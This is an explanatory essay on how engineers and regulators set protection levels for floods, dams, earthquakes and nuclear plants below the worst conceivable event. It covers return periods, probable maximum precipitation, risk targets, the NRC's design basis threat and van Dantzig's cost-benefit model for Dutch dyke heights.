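# Why protection against rare catastrophes is set below the foreseeable worst case

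## What does it mean to protect below the worst case?

The design basis of a sea wall, a dam or a nuclear reactor is the set of events and loads that it must withstand while still doing its job. Engineers choose these before they build, for example a flood of a certain height or an earthquake of a certain strength. They often choose an event smaller than the worst that people at the time have reason to think possible. This can be sensible, because the money for an extra metre of wall might protect more people elsewhere. It can also be a mistake, or the choice of someone with an interest in keeping the wall low. Emergency planners face the same choice when they decide how large a disaster to prepare for, as do developers of advanced AI when they decide which attackers their safeguards must stop.

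The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the design basis of a nuclear facility as the conditions and events "taken explicitly into account in the design", so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. A wall may survive a larger flood than the one its designers planned for, but that flood is outside the design basis because they did not explicitly design the wall to withstand it.

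A beyond-design-basis event is one that is more severe than the design basis or different from everything in it. *Beyond design-basis accidents*, an entry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the term for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. So someone may have foreseen such an event, discussed it and left it out of the design basis.

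Engineers usually also add a safety margin, which is strength or height beyond what the design basis requires. A flood slightly higher than planned does only slight damage if the margin is good, but without one there may be a cliff-edge effect, where damage jumps from minor to disastrous once the load slightly exceeds what the defence can bear. In a draft safety guide, the IAEA (2019) uses a hazard level above the design level to check for this. Engineers work out what the larger event would do to the plant, which shows them how much margin it has and whether a cliff edge lies beyond it.

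### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who argue about whether a defence was strong enough often mean different things by "worst case".

The worst case can mean the most that nature or a machine could physically do, but this can be hard to put a number on. In the 1960 paper *On the Use of Frequency Curves of Stormfloods*, P. J. Wemelsfelder, a chief engineer at the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, looked at storm surges at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. The surge of 1 February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, had reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch datum (roughly mean sea level) there. Calculations showed that surges of 6 to 6.5 metres were not physically impossible, and Wemelsfelder saw no valid reason to assume that the sea would never go higher still. "Possibly there is no limit given by nature", Wemelsfelder wrote, and in that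 case people have to choose a reasonable limit.

Protecting below the worst case can also mean protecting against the worst credible event, the worst that competent people find plausible enough to plan for. Early reactor licensing used this standard. According to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, an NRC history, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission formed a Reactor Safeguard Committee in 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. Teller said that reactor designers could not rely on ordinary trial and error, since a real mistake might be a catastrophe, and so had to carry out their trials "on paper". The committee therefore had each designer write a report that described the worst "plausible mishap", soon known as the maximum credible accident, and showed that the reactor could prevent or mitigate it. North Carolina State College went through this procedure for the first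 civilian reactor, which started up in September 1953.

People disagree, though, about what is credible. The NRC later noted that applicants in the 1950s filed reports that varied widely in how much radioactive material was assumed to escape and what radiation dose was proposed as acceptable. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer was still unhappy in 1967 that regulation relied on arbitrarily chosen accidents. He wanted designers to study a whole spectrum of events, including the probability and consequences of each.

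The third meaning is the foreseeable worst case, the most severe event that people have reason to think possible given the evidence available at the time. It is the fairest standard for judging designers afterwards, since nobody can build for evidence that does not exist yet. This event can be less severe than the physical worst case if evidence for the latter had not yet emerged, and more severe than what experts of the day called credible if they discounted available evidence.

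These meanings run together easily, even in law. American regulations once obliged federal agencies to analyse the worst case whenever they lacked information about the environmental effects of a project. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989, the lower court had wanted an analysis based on "available information", using "reasonable projections of the worst possible consequences". That phrasing takes in the foreseeable, the credible and the possible all at once. The government had already withdrawn the requirement in 1986, and the Supreme Court held that the underlying statute did not impose it. While the justices were preparing their opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled over ten million gallons of oil in Alaska and overwhelmed the clean-up effort, a coincidence that *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst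 Case Analysis" Regulation* calls ironic. (One spill does not show that the old rule would have helped. It does show how far a real event can outrun the preparations for it.)

The worst case is hard to define, partly because someone can nearly always think of something worse. The highest surge on record could coincide with a spring tide, and a dyke could then fail at night, with the pumps out of order and the roads under water. Each addition makes the scenario less likely but not impossible, and there is no obvious place to stop. Every defence of finite height therefore falls short of some possible event, which is not in itself a criticism of the defence. Useful criticism has to address how likely the uncovered event was and what people knew about it.

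### The arithmetic of rare events

Dutch dyke builders used to avoid the problem by mostly taking the highest water level yet observed as their guide (van Dantzig and Hemelrijk, 1958, *Extrapolatie van de frequentielijn der hoge waterstanden te Hoek van Holland*). In 1939 Wemelsfelder argued that they should also consider levels nobody had seen, each of which would occur with a certain frequency in the long run. He counted how often high water had exceeded each height at Hook of Holland and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. Above the lower levels, the points fell close to a straight line, which could be extended to estimate the frequency of levels higher than any on record.

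The 1953 flood bore out Wemelsfelder's evidence that a water level above the record was foreseeable, though not when it would happen. Before the flood, the highest level recorded at Hook of Holland was 3.28 metres, in December 1894. A builder who treated that as the worst case would have built 57 centimetres too low, even though Wemelsfelder's method had been in print for over a decade.

A frequency curve of this kind gives the annual exceedance probability, the chance that an event of a given size or larger occurs in one year. Its inverse is the return period. A flood with an annual exceedance probability of 1% has a return period of 100 years, hence "100-year flood", a name that has misled a great many people. It suggests a timetable. In fact the chance starts afresh each year, and if *p* is the annual probability, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is

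1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 30, this comes to 26%. The U.S. Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives homeowners a similar figure, about one chance in four that a house within reach of the 100-year flood will flood at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a thousand years one would expect about ten such floods, but some might come 15 years or less apart and others more than 150.

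Wemelsfelder disliked the return period for the same reason. The sea has a 63% chance of exceeding the level of a "thousand-year flood" within a thousand years, though the name suggests that it won't. He proposed that designers instead choose how long the danger lasts and how much risk to accept over that whole time. He thought the total risk should never exceed 10%, and that designers should consider 1% or even 0.1% where thousands of lives are at stake. For example, a 1% chance of exceedance in 200 years works out at 1 in 20,000 per year, but nobody has to think about a period of 20,000 years to choose it.

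His figures for Hook of Holland show how much the length of the period matters. The heights are in metres above the Dutch datum.

| Chance that the sea goes higher | Within 1 year | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.90 | 4.05 | 5.00 |
| 1% | 3.55 | 4.80 | 5.70 |
| 0.1% | 4.30 | 5.50 | 6.40 |

The 1953 flood level of 3.85 metres looks extraordinary in the one-year column, but not over 50 years. The chance that the highest flood in a thousand years will exceed it is 97%.

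After the disaster, the Dutch government set up the Delta Commission, which based its design levels on an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. That is a 10% risk over a thousand years, and it corresponds to a flood of about 5 metres on Wemelsfelder's curve for Hook of Holland. Because of the safety margin, the commission expected the defences to withstand a flood ten times rarer, about 5.7 metres on the same curve. The Dutch knew that surges of 6 to 6.5 metres were still possible, but chose to set protection below that level.

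Small probabilities also add up across sites. An event with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.4% chance of striking a particular site in 40 years. Across 100 independent sites, the chance that it strikes at least one in that time is about 33%. A risk that is remote for the owner of one plant can therefore be substantial for the government that licenses all 100. Real sites are not fully independent. Neighbours on one coast face the same storms, which makes it somewhat less likely that at least one site is hit but more likely that several are hit together. An event beyond the design level also doesn't always cause a disaster, because the safety margin or another independent layer of protection may hold (engineers call such layering defence in depth).

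### Four ways to fall short

When water comes over a wall, the result looks much the same whatever the reason for the wall's height. But protection may fall below the foreseeable worst case for four quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes officials deliberately set protection below the worst case. In the 1960s the U.S. government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the 1% flood, knowing that larger floods happen. According to the USGS, officials thought this was a fair balance between protecting the public and overly stringent regulation. Better flood measurements will not settle whether the balance is right, because that question is about costs and lives. The people who live with the choice also need to know about it. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* points out that communities often build up behind levees designed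 for the 100-year storm, believing that no breach will come for a century. Even if the choice was sound when officials made it, it gets worse if it draws more people into the flood's path.

Sometimes the designers underestimated the hazard. Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk found an example in the Dutch record. They first drew a straight line through the frequencies of all the high waters at Hook of Holland, about 49,000 in total. Extended upwards, the line gave a level of 5 metres an annual frequency of 7.1 in a million, or once in about 140,000 years. But most of those high waters came from calm weather or summer. They had little bearing on dangerous storms, and they tilted the line so that extreme levels looked too rare. Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk then used only the peak levels from 332 depressions that a meteorologist had picked out as potentially dangerous, mainly by their tracks. The frequency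 of the 5-metre level rose to 1.5 in 10,000, or once in about 6,700 years. The two estimates differed by a factor of 21, although both were made in good faith from the same gauge. The remedy is better science, plus some margin for what it still misses. American reactor rules require such a margin. Designers must consider the most severe natural events on record near the site and allow for how short and inaccurate the record is.

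A standard can also go out of date, even if the original calculation was sound. The USGS warns that the size of a 100-year flood may change as people pave over land and alter rivers, and as long-term climate patterns shift. Somebody therefore needs the duty to repeat the calculation periodically and the power to order a backfit, which is a change to an existing facility made because standards or knowledge have changed since its approval.

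Finally, someone may have chosen data or assumptions because they lead to a cheaper answer. This is the hardest to establish from the outside. The planner of the New Orleans flood defences left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations as outliers, according to Legal Planet, which credits the point to the legal scholar Doug Kysar. That does not prove intent, since statisticians routinely drop outliers, often for good reason. But outliers are the most informative data in a calculation about extremes, and a planner who wanted a lower wall could get one by dropping them. More research will not fix this if the people who want the cheaper answer also decide which results count. Fixing it requires reviewers who are independent of those people and can see the unused data.

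## How is the level of protection chosen?

Designers of defences choose which event to withstand in five main ways. They can take the largest event on record and add a margin, estimate the largest event nature could produce, fix a return period, start from a tolerable chance of harm, or ask what the defender can reasonably handle. Many standards combine these methods, each of which leaves out something different.

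### The largest recorded event plus a margin

The oldest method needs little more than historical records. Engineers find the largest recorded event for a site or region and add a margin, because a larger one may come later.

In March 1913 a flood killed more than 360 people in the valley of the Great Miami River in Ohio. The towns along the river formed the Miami Conservancy District, and its chief engineer, Arthur Morgan, designed dams and levees for a flood 40% larger than that one. His staff also compiled a catalogue of great storms across the eastern United States. They left the storm with markedly more rain than the others, which hit North Carolina in July 1916, out of the design. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), they did so because "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier" of the Blue Ridge. The decision was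 reasonable, but it shows how much the level of protection can depend on whether a single storm is included.

The weakness of the method is that the answer depends on how long people have kept records. Suppose that the years are independent and the climate is steady. The largest event in *n* past years and *m* future years is then equally likely to fall in any of them, so the chance that the future breaks the record is

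*m* / (*n* + *m*)

If a dam is meant to last 50 years and the records cover 100, the chance that a flood during the dam's life will exceed the largest on record is one in three. With only 50 years of records, it is one in two. Adding a margin to the largest recorded flood lowers the chance that the dam's design level will be exceeded, but engineers can't calculate by how much with this method. A 40% margin adds far more safety if the recorded flood was exceptionally rare than if it was ordinary, and engineers may not be able to tell which it was from a short record.

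### An estimated physical maximum

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people, for the heaviest rain they believed physically possible. They call this rainfall the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) and the flood it would cause the probable maximum flood. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and designers of nuclear plants use the same rainfall estimates.

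The procedure grew out of Morgan's storm catalogue. Meteorologists begin with the great storms on record. Much of the data comes from "bucket surveys", in which investigators measure the water in containers that happened to be outdoors. The figure of 780 millimetres in 4.5 hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 came from a mason jar.

A valley may have escaped disaster for a century by luck, so the meteorologists then ask which storms from elsewhere in the region could just as well have struck it. This step, called storm transposition, makes up for a short local record by using storms recorded across a larger area.

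Next they work out how much rain each storm would have dropped in the dampest air that could occur there. The rain *P* from a storm is roughly

*P* = *E* × *q* × *w* × *D*

where *q* is the moisture in the air, *w* the speed at which the air rises, *D* the duration of the storm and *E* the efficiency with which moisture turns into rain. Nobody measured *w* in the old storms. Meteorologists therefore assume that at least one storm in the catalogue came close to the strongest combination of *E* and *w* that nature can produce, and they scale up only the moisture:

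PMP = *P*(observed) × *q*(maximum) / *q*(observed)

For example, if a storm dropped 400 millimetres from air that held 50 millimetres of water, and the air there can hold as much as 65, the rainfall is multiplied by 65/50, or 1.3, to give an estimate of 520 millimetres. In practice analysts limit this scaling factor to 1.5, though nobody has given a clear justification for that number.

After correcting for terrain, meteorologists traditionally draw smooth curves over the highest rainfall totals for storms of different sizes and durations, so that gaps in the storm catalogue do not lower the estimates. Hydrologists put the resulting rainfall into a model of the river basin, together with assumptions about how wet the ground already is. The model gives the probable maximum flood, which the dam must pass without failing.

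The National Academies committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded past estimates. The steps also rest on judgement. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend on where the Smethport storm could have occurred. The federal maps of 1978 allow it anywhere in a belt about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, with a boundary near the western crest of the Appalachians. The committee called that boundary plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it. The moisture formula is also flawed, because damper air seems to make storms more vigorous. Recent research suggests that the heaviest one-hour rainfall grows 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the moisture does.

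So the PMP is a very rare rainfall with no stated probability. In parts of the western United States, rough estimates of the chance of exceeding it in a given year range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. For Whittier Narrows Dam, near Los Angeles, the central estimate is about 1 in 21,000, but the uncertainty spans nearly three orders of magnitude. Two dams that meet the standard may therefore offer very different protection.

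The committee proposed to redefine PMP as the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Estimates could then change with the climate and include a stated uncertainty. Someone would also have to choose the probability, which the committee did not do. It noted that an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for every high-hazard dam would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year across the country, which the public would be unlikely to accept. Multiplying 16,000 dams by 1 in 10,000 gives 1.6 failures a year, assuming that every dam just meets the standard and fails whenever the rain exceeds it. At 1 in a million, the same calculation gives about one failure in 60 years.

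The old approach can be defended. Dams very rarely fail because a flood exceeded their design, as the National Academies acknowledge, and an earlier committee found in 1994 that the approach's flaws did not justify immediate widespread change, partly because there was no clearly better alternative. An official maximum also spares regulators from stating how many dam failures they will accept, although the risk exists even if they don't state it.

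National efforts to calculate PMP stopped in 1999, and some regions still use figures more than 60 years old. A 2022 law directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to modernize the estimates, and work has begun. According to NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, the first new estimates should appear by June 2030 if Congress fully funds the work, with updates at least every ten years after that.

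In October 2026 the project's leader, Kelly Mahoney, reported that the team had doubled its library of extreme storms to 40. Mahoney (2026) also explains in *Project Updates* that computers are now running detailed simulations of several decades of weather, and that the first set should be complete by early to mid 2027. A working group that will deal with the definition, among other things, still exists only in draft. Mahoney gives no probability to replace the upper limit. Funding is also uncertain because the original funding was due to end in September 2026, and in December 2025 Mahoney could not say what would replace it.

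### A fixed return period

Designers who use a return period decide how rare an event the defence must withstand, then estimate how large an event of that rarity is. This means they don't have to determine the largest possible event.

The best-known example is the 1% flood used by the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program. Hydrologists take the highest flow in each year of a river's record and fit a standard probability curve to these peaks. They use the curve to find the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year. A hydraulic model converts this flow into water levels, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the area that would flood. Communities in the programme must generally require new houses in that area to have their lowest floor at or above the flood level, and lenders must require flood insurance for most mortgages there.

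If a river levee stands at least three feet above the 1% flood level and meets other engineering requirements, FEMA can map the land behind it as protected from that flood. Owners there then no longer have to buy flood insurance. The three feet are a safety margin that covers some larger floods, but a flood that tops the levee will reach houses whose owners may have had no official reason to insure.

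The 1% standard is easy to explain and enforce. Its main weakness is that it limits how often water may exceed the design level but does not account for the consequences when it does. A levee protecting a few farms and a levee protecting a city can both meet the standard, though failure of the city's levee could kill hundreds of people.

Choosing a much longer return period would help, but there is soon too little data to make reliable estimates. Sixty years of measurements on a river provide a fair amount of information about the 1% flood, but very little about the flood with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any year. NOAA advises against using its national rainfall-frequency estimates beyond the 1,000-year event.

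### A risk target

A regulator can set the tolerable probability of harm and derive the design from it, instead of setting the frequency of the event that the design must withstand. American building codes switched to this approach for earthquakes.

The older codes used maps of the shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years at each site, a return period of about 2,500 years. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) explains that this makes the chance of collapse equal across sites only if every building collapses exactly when the shaking exceeds the mapped value. Some buildings survive much stronger shaking and others collapse in weaker shaking, so the risk also depends on how quickly stronger shaking becomes rarer at a site, which differs from region to region.

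The standard ASCE 7-10, which the American Society of Civil Engineers published in 2010, therefore introduced maps that aim for a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. The calculation combines two curves. A hazard curve *H*(*a*) gives the annual probability that shaking exceeds a strength *a*, and a fragility curve *F*(*a*) gives the chance that a building collapses at that strength. The annual frequency of collapse is

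λ = ∫ *F*(*a*) |d*H*(*a*)/d*a*| d*a*

For each strength of shaking, analysts multiply how often it occurs by the chance that it brings the building down, then add up the results. They assume that a building designed for the mapped shaking has a 10% chance of collapse if that shaking occurs. If the total is above the target, they raise the mapped value, which moves the fragility curve, and calculate again.

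The result depends heavily on that fragility curve, which is generic. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that the maps may set requirements too low where the geology differs greatly from the setting the curve was based on.

The code also departs from its own target near very active faults. A fault such as the San Andreas can produce a large earthquake every century or two, so a 2,500-year calculation includes a dozen or more of them. The design value then reflects the most violent shaking that any of these might cause, which is well above what a typical large earthquake on the fault would produce. To cap this value, engineers estimate the shaking from the fault's characteristic earthquake, the large event it tends to repeat, and choose a level that about one such earthquake in six would exceed at the site. If this level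 is lower than the risk-based value, they may design for it instead, subject to a minimum. Buildings near these faults can therefore have more than a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, and the code does not specify how much more.

Engineers have tried to remove this exception. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) describes one proposal to raise the tolerated collapse risk modestly across the whole country, which would remove the perceived need for caps in California. Another would accept a higher risk near the most active faults and leave the target unchanged elsewhere. Both proposals would have stated the accepted risk explicitly, but the 2020 edition of the national recommended provisions adopted neither.

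Calderon and Baker (2026) compared ground-motion records from the western United States with several current design levels and found that multiple recordings exceeded every one of them. The cases above the risk-targeted level were concentrated close to active California faults, mostly in earthquakes of moderate magnitude, and the cap added to their number. This does not prove that the levels are wrong, because with many instruments running for decades, some will record shaking expected at any one site only once in thousands of years. Shaking above the design level also does not always make a building collapse. But the study does show that the cap has visible effects where strong shaking is most common.

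Nuclear regulators set a target for core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident seriously damages a reactor's fuel. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the plant's safety systems, multiplying by the chance that each system fails. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that all its backup generators fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and that in 1 of 10 of those the crew cannot restore power in time. This sequence adds 1 in 200,000 per year to the total. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for the sum of all sequences. If the 103 commercial reactors that the United States had in 2006 all sat exactly at the benchmark, the country could expect about one core damage accident per century. (The containment building might still keep most of the radioactive material in.)

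Unlike core damage frequency, an F–N curve reflects how many people live nearby. It plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*, and the regulator draws a line that the curve should stay below. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, has proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. If the limit is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident killing 500 or more is 1 in 50,000 per year.

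American dam regulators use a similar chart, which plots the probability of failure against its consequences. When the National Academies committee placed four example dams on it, no single flood probability was right for all of them. A dam above a city has to withstand a rarer flood than one above empty farmland, and a fixed return period doesn't account for that difference.

British law adds a duty to go beyond the limit. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually describe as making it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway gave way. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A £1 million improvement that prevents £800,000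 of harm fails an ordinary economic test, like the one behind the current Dutch flood standards, but a British employer might well still have to make it.

In applying this duty, the Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in nearly all circumstances. It usually asks for no further action when the risk is below 1 in a million. The ALARP test matters most between these limits, where the outcome depends a good deal on who estimates the costs. The operator normally does this, although a regulator can challenge the estimate.

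All these targets apply to calculated risk, so an accident sequence the analysts never thought of adds nothing to the total. They work least well for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can look for a sequence the analysts considered too unlikely to matter.

### What the defender can be expected to handle

Nobody has a credible estimate of how often terrorists will attack a particular reactor. Security planners therefore describe the attackers that the plant must keep from destroying or disabling its vital equipment. This description, called the design basis threat, covers the number of attackers, their weapons, tactics and equipment, and any help from inside the plant.

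The NRC issued its first design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s and added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a larger revision in April 2003. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the commission made that revision.

NRC analysts began with intelligence on what terrorists had done. They looked at whether a group had used a weapon in a stable country or only in a civil war, how easily others could buy it, and whether its targets had been as well guarded as a reactor. They set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells, reasoning that a larger group was more likely to be discovered. For vehicle bombs, they studied earlier attacks, including the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which had the force of 4,800 pounds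 of TNT. The exact numbers in the final document are secret.

The commission did not intend the result to cover the worst possible attack. Plants do not have to defend against an attack from the air or by an "enemy of the United States". The exclusion for enemies dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The commissioners argued that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop everything and that the government must deal with the rest.

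In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some sites had too little land to keep a truck far enough away. It also objected to several weapons, one of which would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped a number of the weapons. They kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners later removed it.

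The commissioners removed two weapons that their analysts had thought attackers could plausibly use. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commission had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably handle, and officials told the auditors that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

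GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, and did not conclude that industry had dictated the outcome. NRC officials said that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. But the analysts had collected industry's objections while they were assessing the threat. In GAO's view, this created the appearance that the changes reflected what industry found feasible to defend against rather than what terrorists could do. The concern is strengthened by the fact that the Department of Energy, which also protects sites against radioactive sabotage and used similar intelligence, listed weapons that the NRC did not.

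Cost and feasibility are legitimate reasons to limit what a plant must do, but they cause problems when they influence the description of the attacker. If analysts conclude that terrorists may have a certain weapon and the commission then decides that plants need not defend against it, everyone involved can see the gap that the police or the army must cover. Leaving the weapon out of the assessment hides that gap. Exercises may not reveal it either, because the mock attackers who test the plants could normally use only the numbers and weapons in the design basis threat.

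The NRC later changed the procedure. According to GAO's follow-up, the analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before they deal with outside comments, and another branch evaluates those comments before the analysts do. In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors in a new revision, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The changes listed by the Congressional Research Service (2006) include several teams attacking from different directions and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault.

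Each of the five methods leaves something different uncovered:

| Method | Example | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Largest recorded event plus a margin | Ohio's 1913 flood plus 40% | Events too rare to appear in the record, if they exceed the margin |
| Estimated physical maximum | Probable maximum precipitation for high-hazard dams | Storms above the estimate, with a probability that the standard does not state |
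| Fixed return period | The 1% flood in U.S. flood insurance | Rarer floods beyond any margin, however many people they would hit |
| Risk target | 1% chance of building collapse in 50 years; core damage at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | The risk that the target accepts, plus any failure missing from the calculation |
| What the defender can be expected to handle | The NRC's design basis threat | Plausible attackers who are too strong or too costly for the plant to stop, unless the government stops them |

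## When does more protection stop being worth its cost?

Engineers can nearly always build a defence stronger than its standard requires, but beyond some point the extra strength costs more than the damage it is likely to prevent. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig, who had helped re-estimate the storm surges at Hook of Holland, also worked out how to find that point.

The flood of February 1953 broke the Dutch dykes in 67 places and covered more than 150,000 hectares. That October, the director of the Hydraulic Laboratory in Delft asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, where van Dantzig worked, how high to build the dykes. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) looked for the height that would minimize the combined cost of the dykes and future floods.

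### The best height for a dyke

Suppose that a dyke protects some low-lying land and that raising it costs *k* per metre. Each extra metre cuts the yearly probability of a flood by the same proportion, as Wemelsfelder's straight line on logarithmic paper implies. If *p*₀ is the probability at the present height and *H* the number of metres added, the new probability is

*p* = *p*₀ exp(−*αH*)

where *α* measures how quickly floods become rarer with height.

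Van Dantzig assumed that a flood destroys everything behind the dyke, worth *V*, and that people repair the dyke within a year. If the chance of a flood each year is *p*, the expected loss (the average over a very long time) is *pV* per year. To compare this with a one-off building cost, he treated the problem as insurance and asked how large a fund would pay for all future floods out of its interest. At an interest rate *r*, the fund must hold *pV*/*r*. For example, an expected loss of €3 million a year requires a fund of €100 million at 3% interest.

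The total to minimise is therefore

*kH* + *pV*/*r*

Raising the dyke slightly increases the first term at a rate of *k* per metre and reduces the second at a rate of *αpV*/*r*. More height pays for itself as long as the reduction is larger. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

*p*(best) = *rk* / (*αV*)

*H*(best) = ln(*p*₀ / *p*(best)) / *α*

So the best flood probability is higher where dykes are expensive and lower where there is more to lose. The present probability *p*₀ affects how many metres the builders must add, but not the probability they should aim for. The formula does not include the worst flood the sea could produce.

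An invented area has €10 billion to lose in a flood. Raising its dyke costs €50 million per metre, the interest rate is 3%, and the present flood probability is 1 in 100 per year. Each added metre makes floods ten times rarer, so *α* is 2.303. The best flood probability is about 1 in 15,000 per year, which requires raising the dyke by 2.19 metres.

| Metres added | Yearly flood probability | Building cost (€ million) | Fund for future floods (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
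|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 333 | 383 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 2.19 | 1 in 15,000 | 109 | 22 | 131 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 150 | 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.3 | 200 |

Now suppose there is good evidence for a larger flood, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year. Building for it would cost €41 million more than stopping at 2.19 metres and would avoid only €18 million of expected loss. By this test, a community is right to stop at 2.19 metres, even though that leaves it exposed to a flood it can foresee. The sea has a 0.65% chance of topping the dyke within a century, and if it does, that will not show the calculation was wrong.

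If the area has €100 billion to lose, the best flood probability is about 1 in 150,000, so the builders should go beyond the 1-in-100,000-year flood. The step that cost €41 million and avoided €18 million in losses would avoid €184 million here.

The best height rises slowly with *V*, though, because it depends on the logarithm of *V*. In this example, multiplying the potential loss by ten raises the best height by only one metre, and doubling it adds 30 centimetres. People can therefore disagree a good deal about what a flood would cost and still roughly agree on how high the dyke should be.

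Van Dantzig also included a fixed cost for starting work. It does not change the best height once work begins, but it can make a small improvement not worth starting. If the invented dyke had already been raised by two metres, the last 19 centimetres would save only about €2 million overall, so a fixed cost above that amount would make them not worth adding.

### How the Netherlands used the calculation

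Van Dantzig knew many of his inputs only roughly, so he looked for a dike height that would be enough even under unfavourable assumptions. Taking the most pessimistic realistic value for every input gave 6.73 metres, but he considered about 6 metres reasonable.

According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Delta Commission's cost-benefit analysis put the optimal flood probability for Central Holland below 8 in a million per year, or about 1 in 125,000. The commission chose a less strict standard of 1 in 10,000 because it considered the calculation very uncertain and assumed that a flood would not do the maximum damage. It also expected the dykes' safety margin to bring protection close to the calculated optimum.

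Other areas did not get a full cost-benefit analysis. Kind (2014) explains in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that the commission set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing potential damage there with Central Holland's, without considering the cost of the dykes. Along the Rhine and Meuse, a separate committee in 1993 considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dyke works had done so much environmental damage. The river standard became 1 in 1,250.

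Van Dantzig's model allowed for economic growth, but his solution returns the dyke to the same flood probability after each reinforcement. The economist Carel Eijgenraam calls this "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006). As the wealth behind a dyke grows, the same flood probability means a larger expected loss. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) therefore makes the expected yearly loss the key variable, so the flood probability has to fall as wealth grows.

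The timing of the work matters too. Rising water and sinking land make floods more likely each year, but starting work has a fixed cost, so frequent small repairs are wasteful. In the model Kind used, an extension of Eijgenraam's, it is usually best to wait and then make floods about ten times rarer in one go. Kind puts the standard between the highest and lowest flood probabilities in this cycle. A dyke that falls below the standard still has about 20 years before reinforcement becomes urgent, roughly as long as large Dutch projects take.

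These methods had a practical test in 2008, when a second Delta Committee recommended raising all the standards at least tenfold because population and wealth had grown so much. The dyke improvements would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, concluded that raising the legal standards was efficient in only three critical regions.

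Kind's figures for five areas show why a uniform increase made little sense. The damage in the table includes deaths and injuries, converted into money.

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 (€ million) | Cost of making floods ten times rarer (€ million) | Legal standard at the time | Economic optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | 75,052 | 348 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | 70,824 | 850 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,700 |
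| Zutphen | 6,601 | 35 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Gelderse Vallei, Rhine side | 58,228 | 14 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 159,600 |
| Terschelling | 450 | 49 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 300 |

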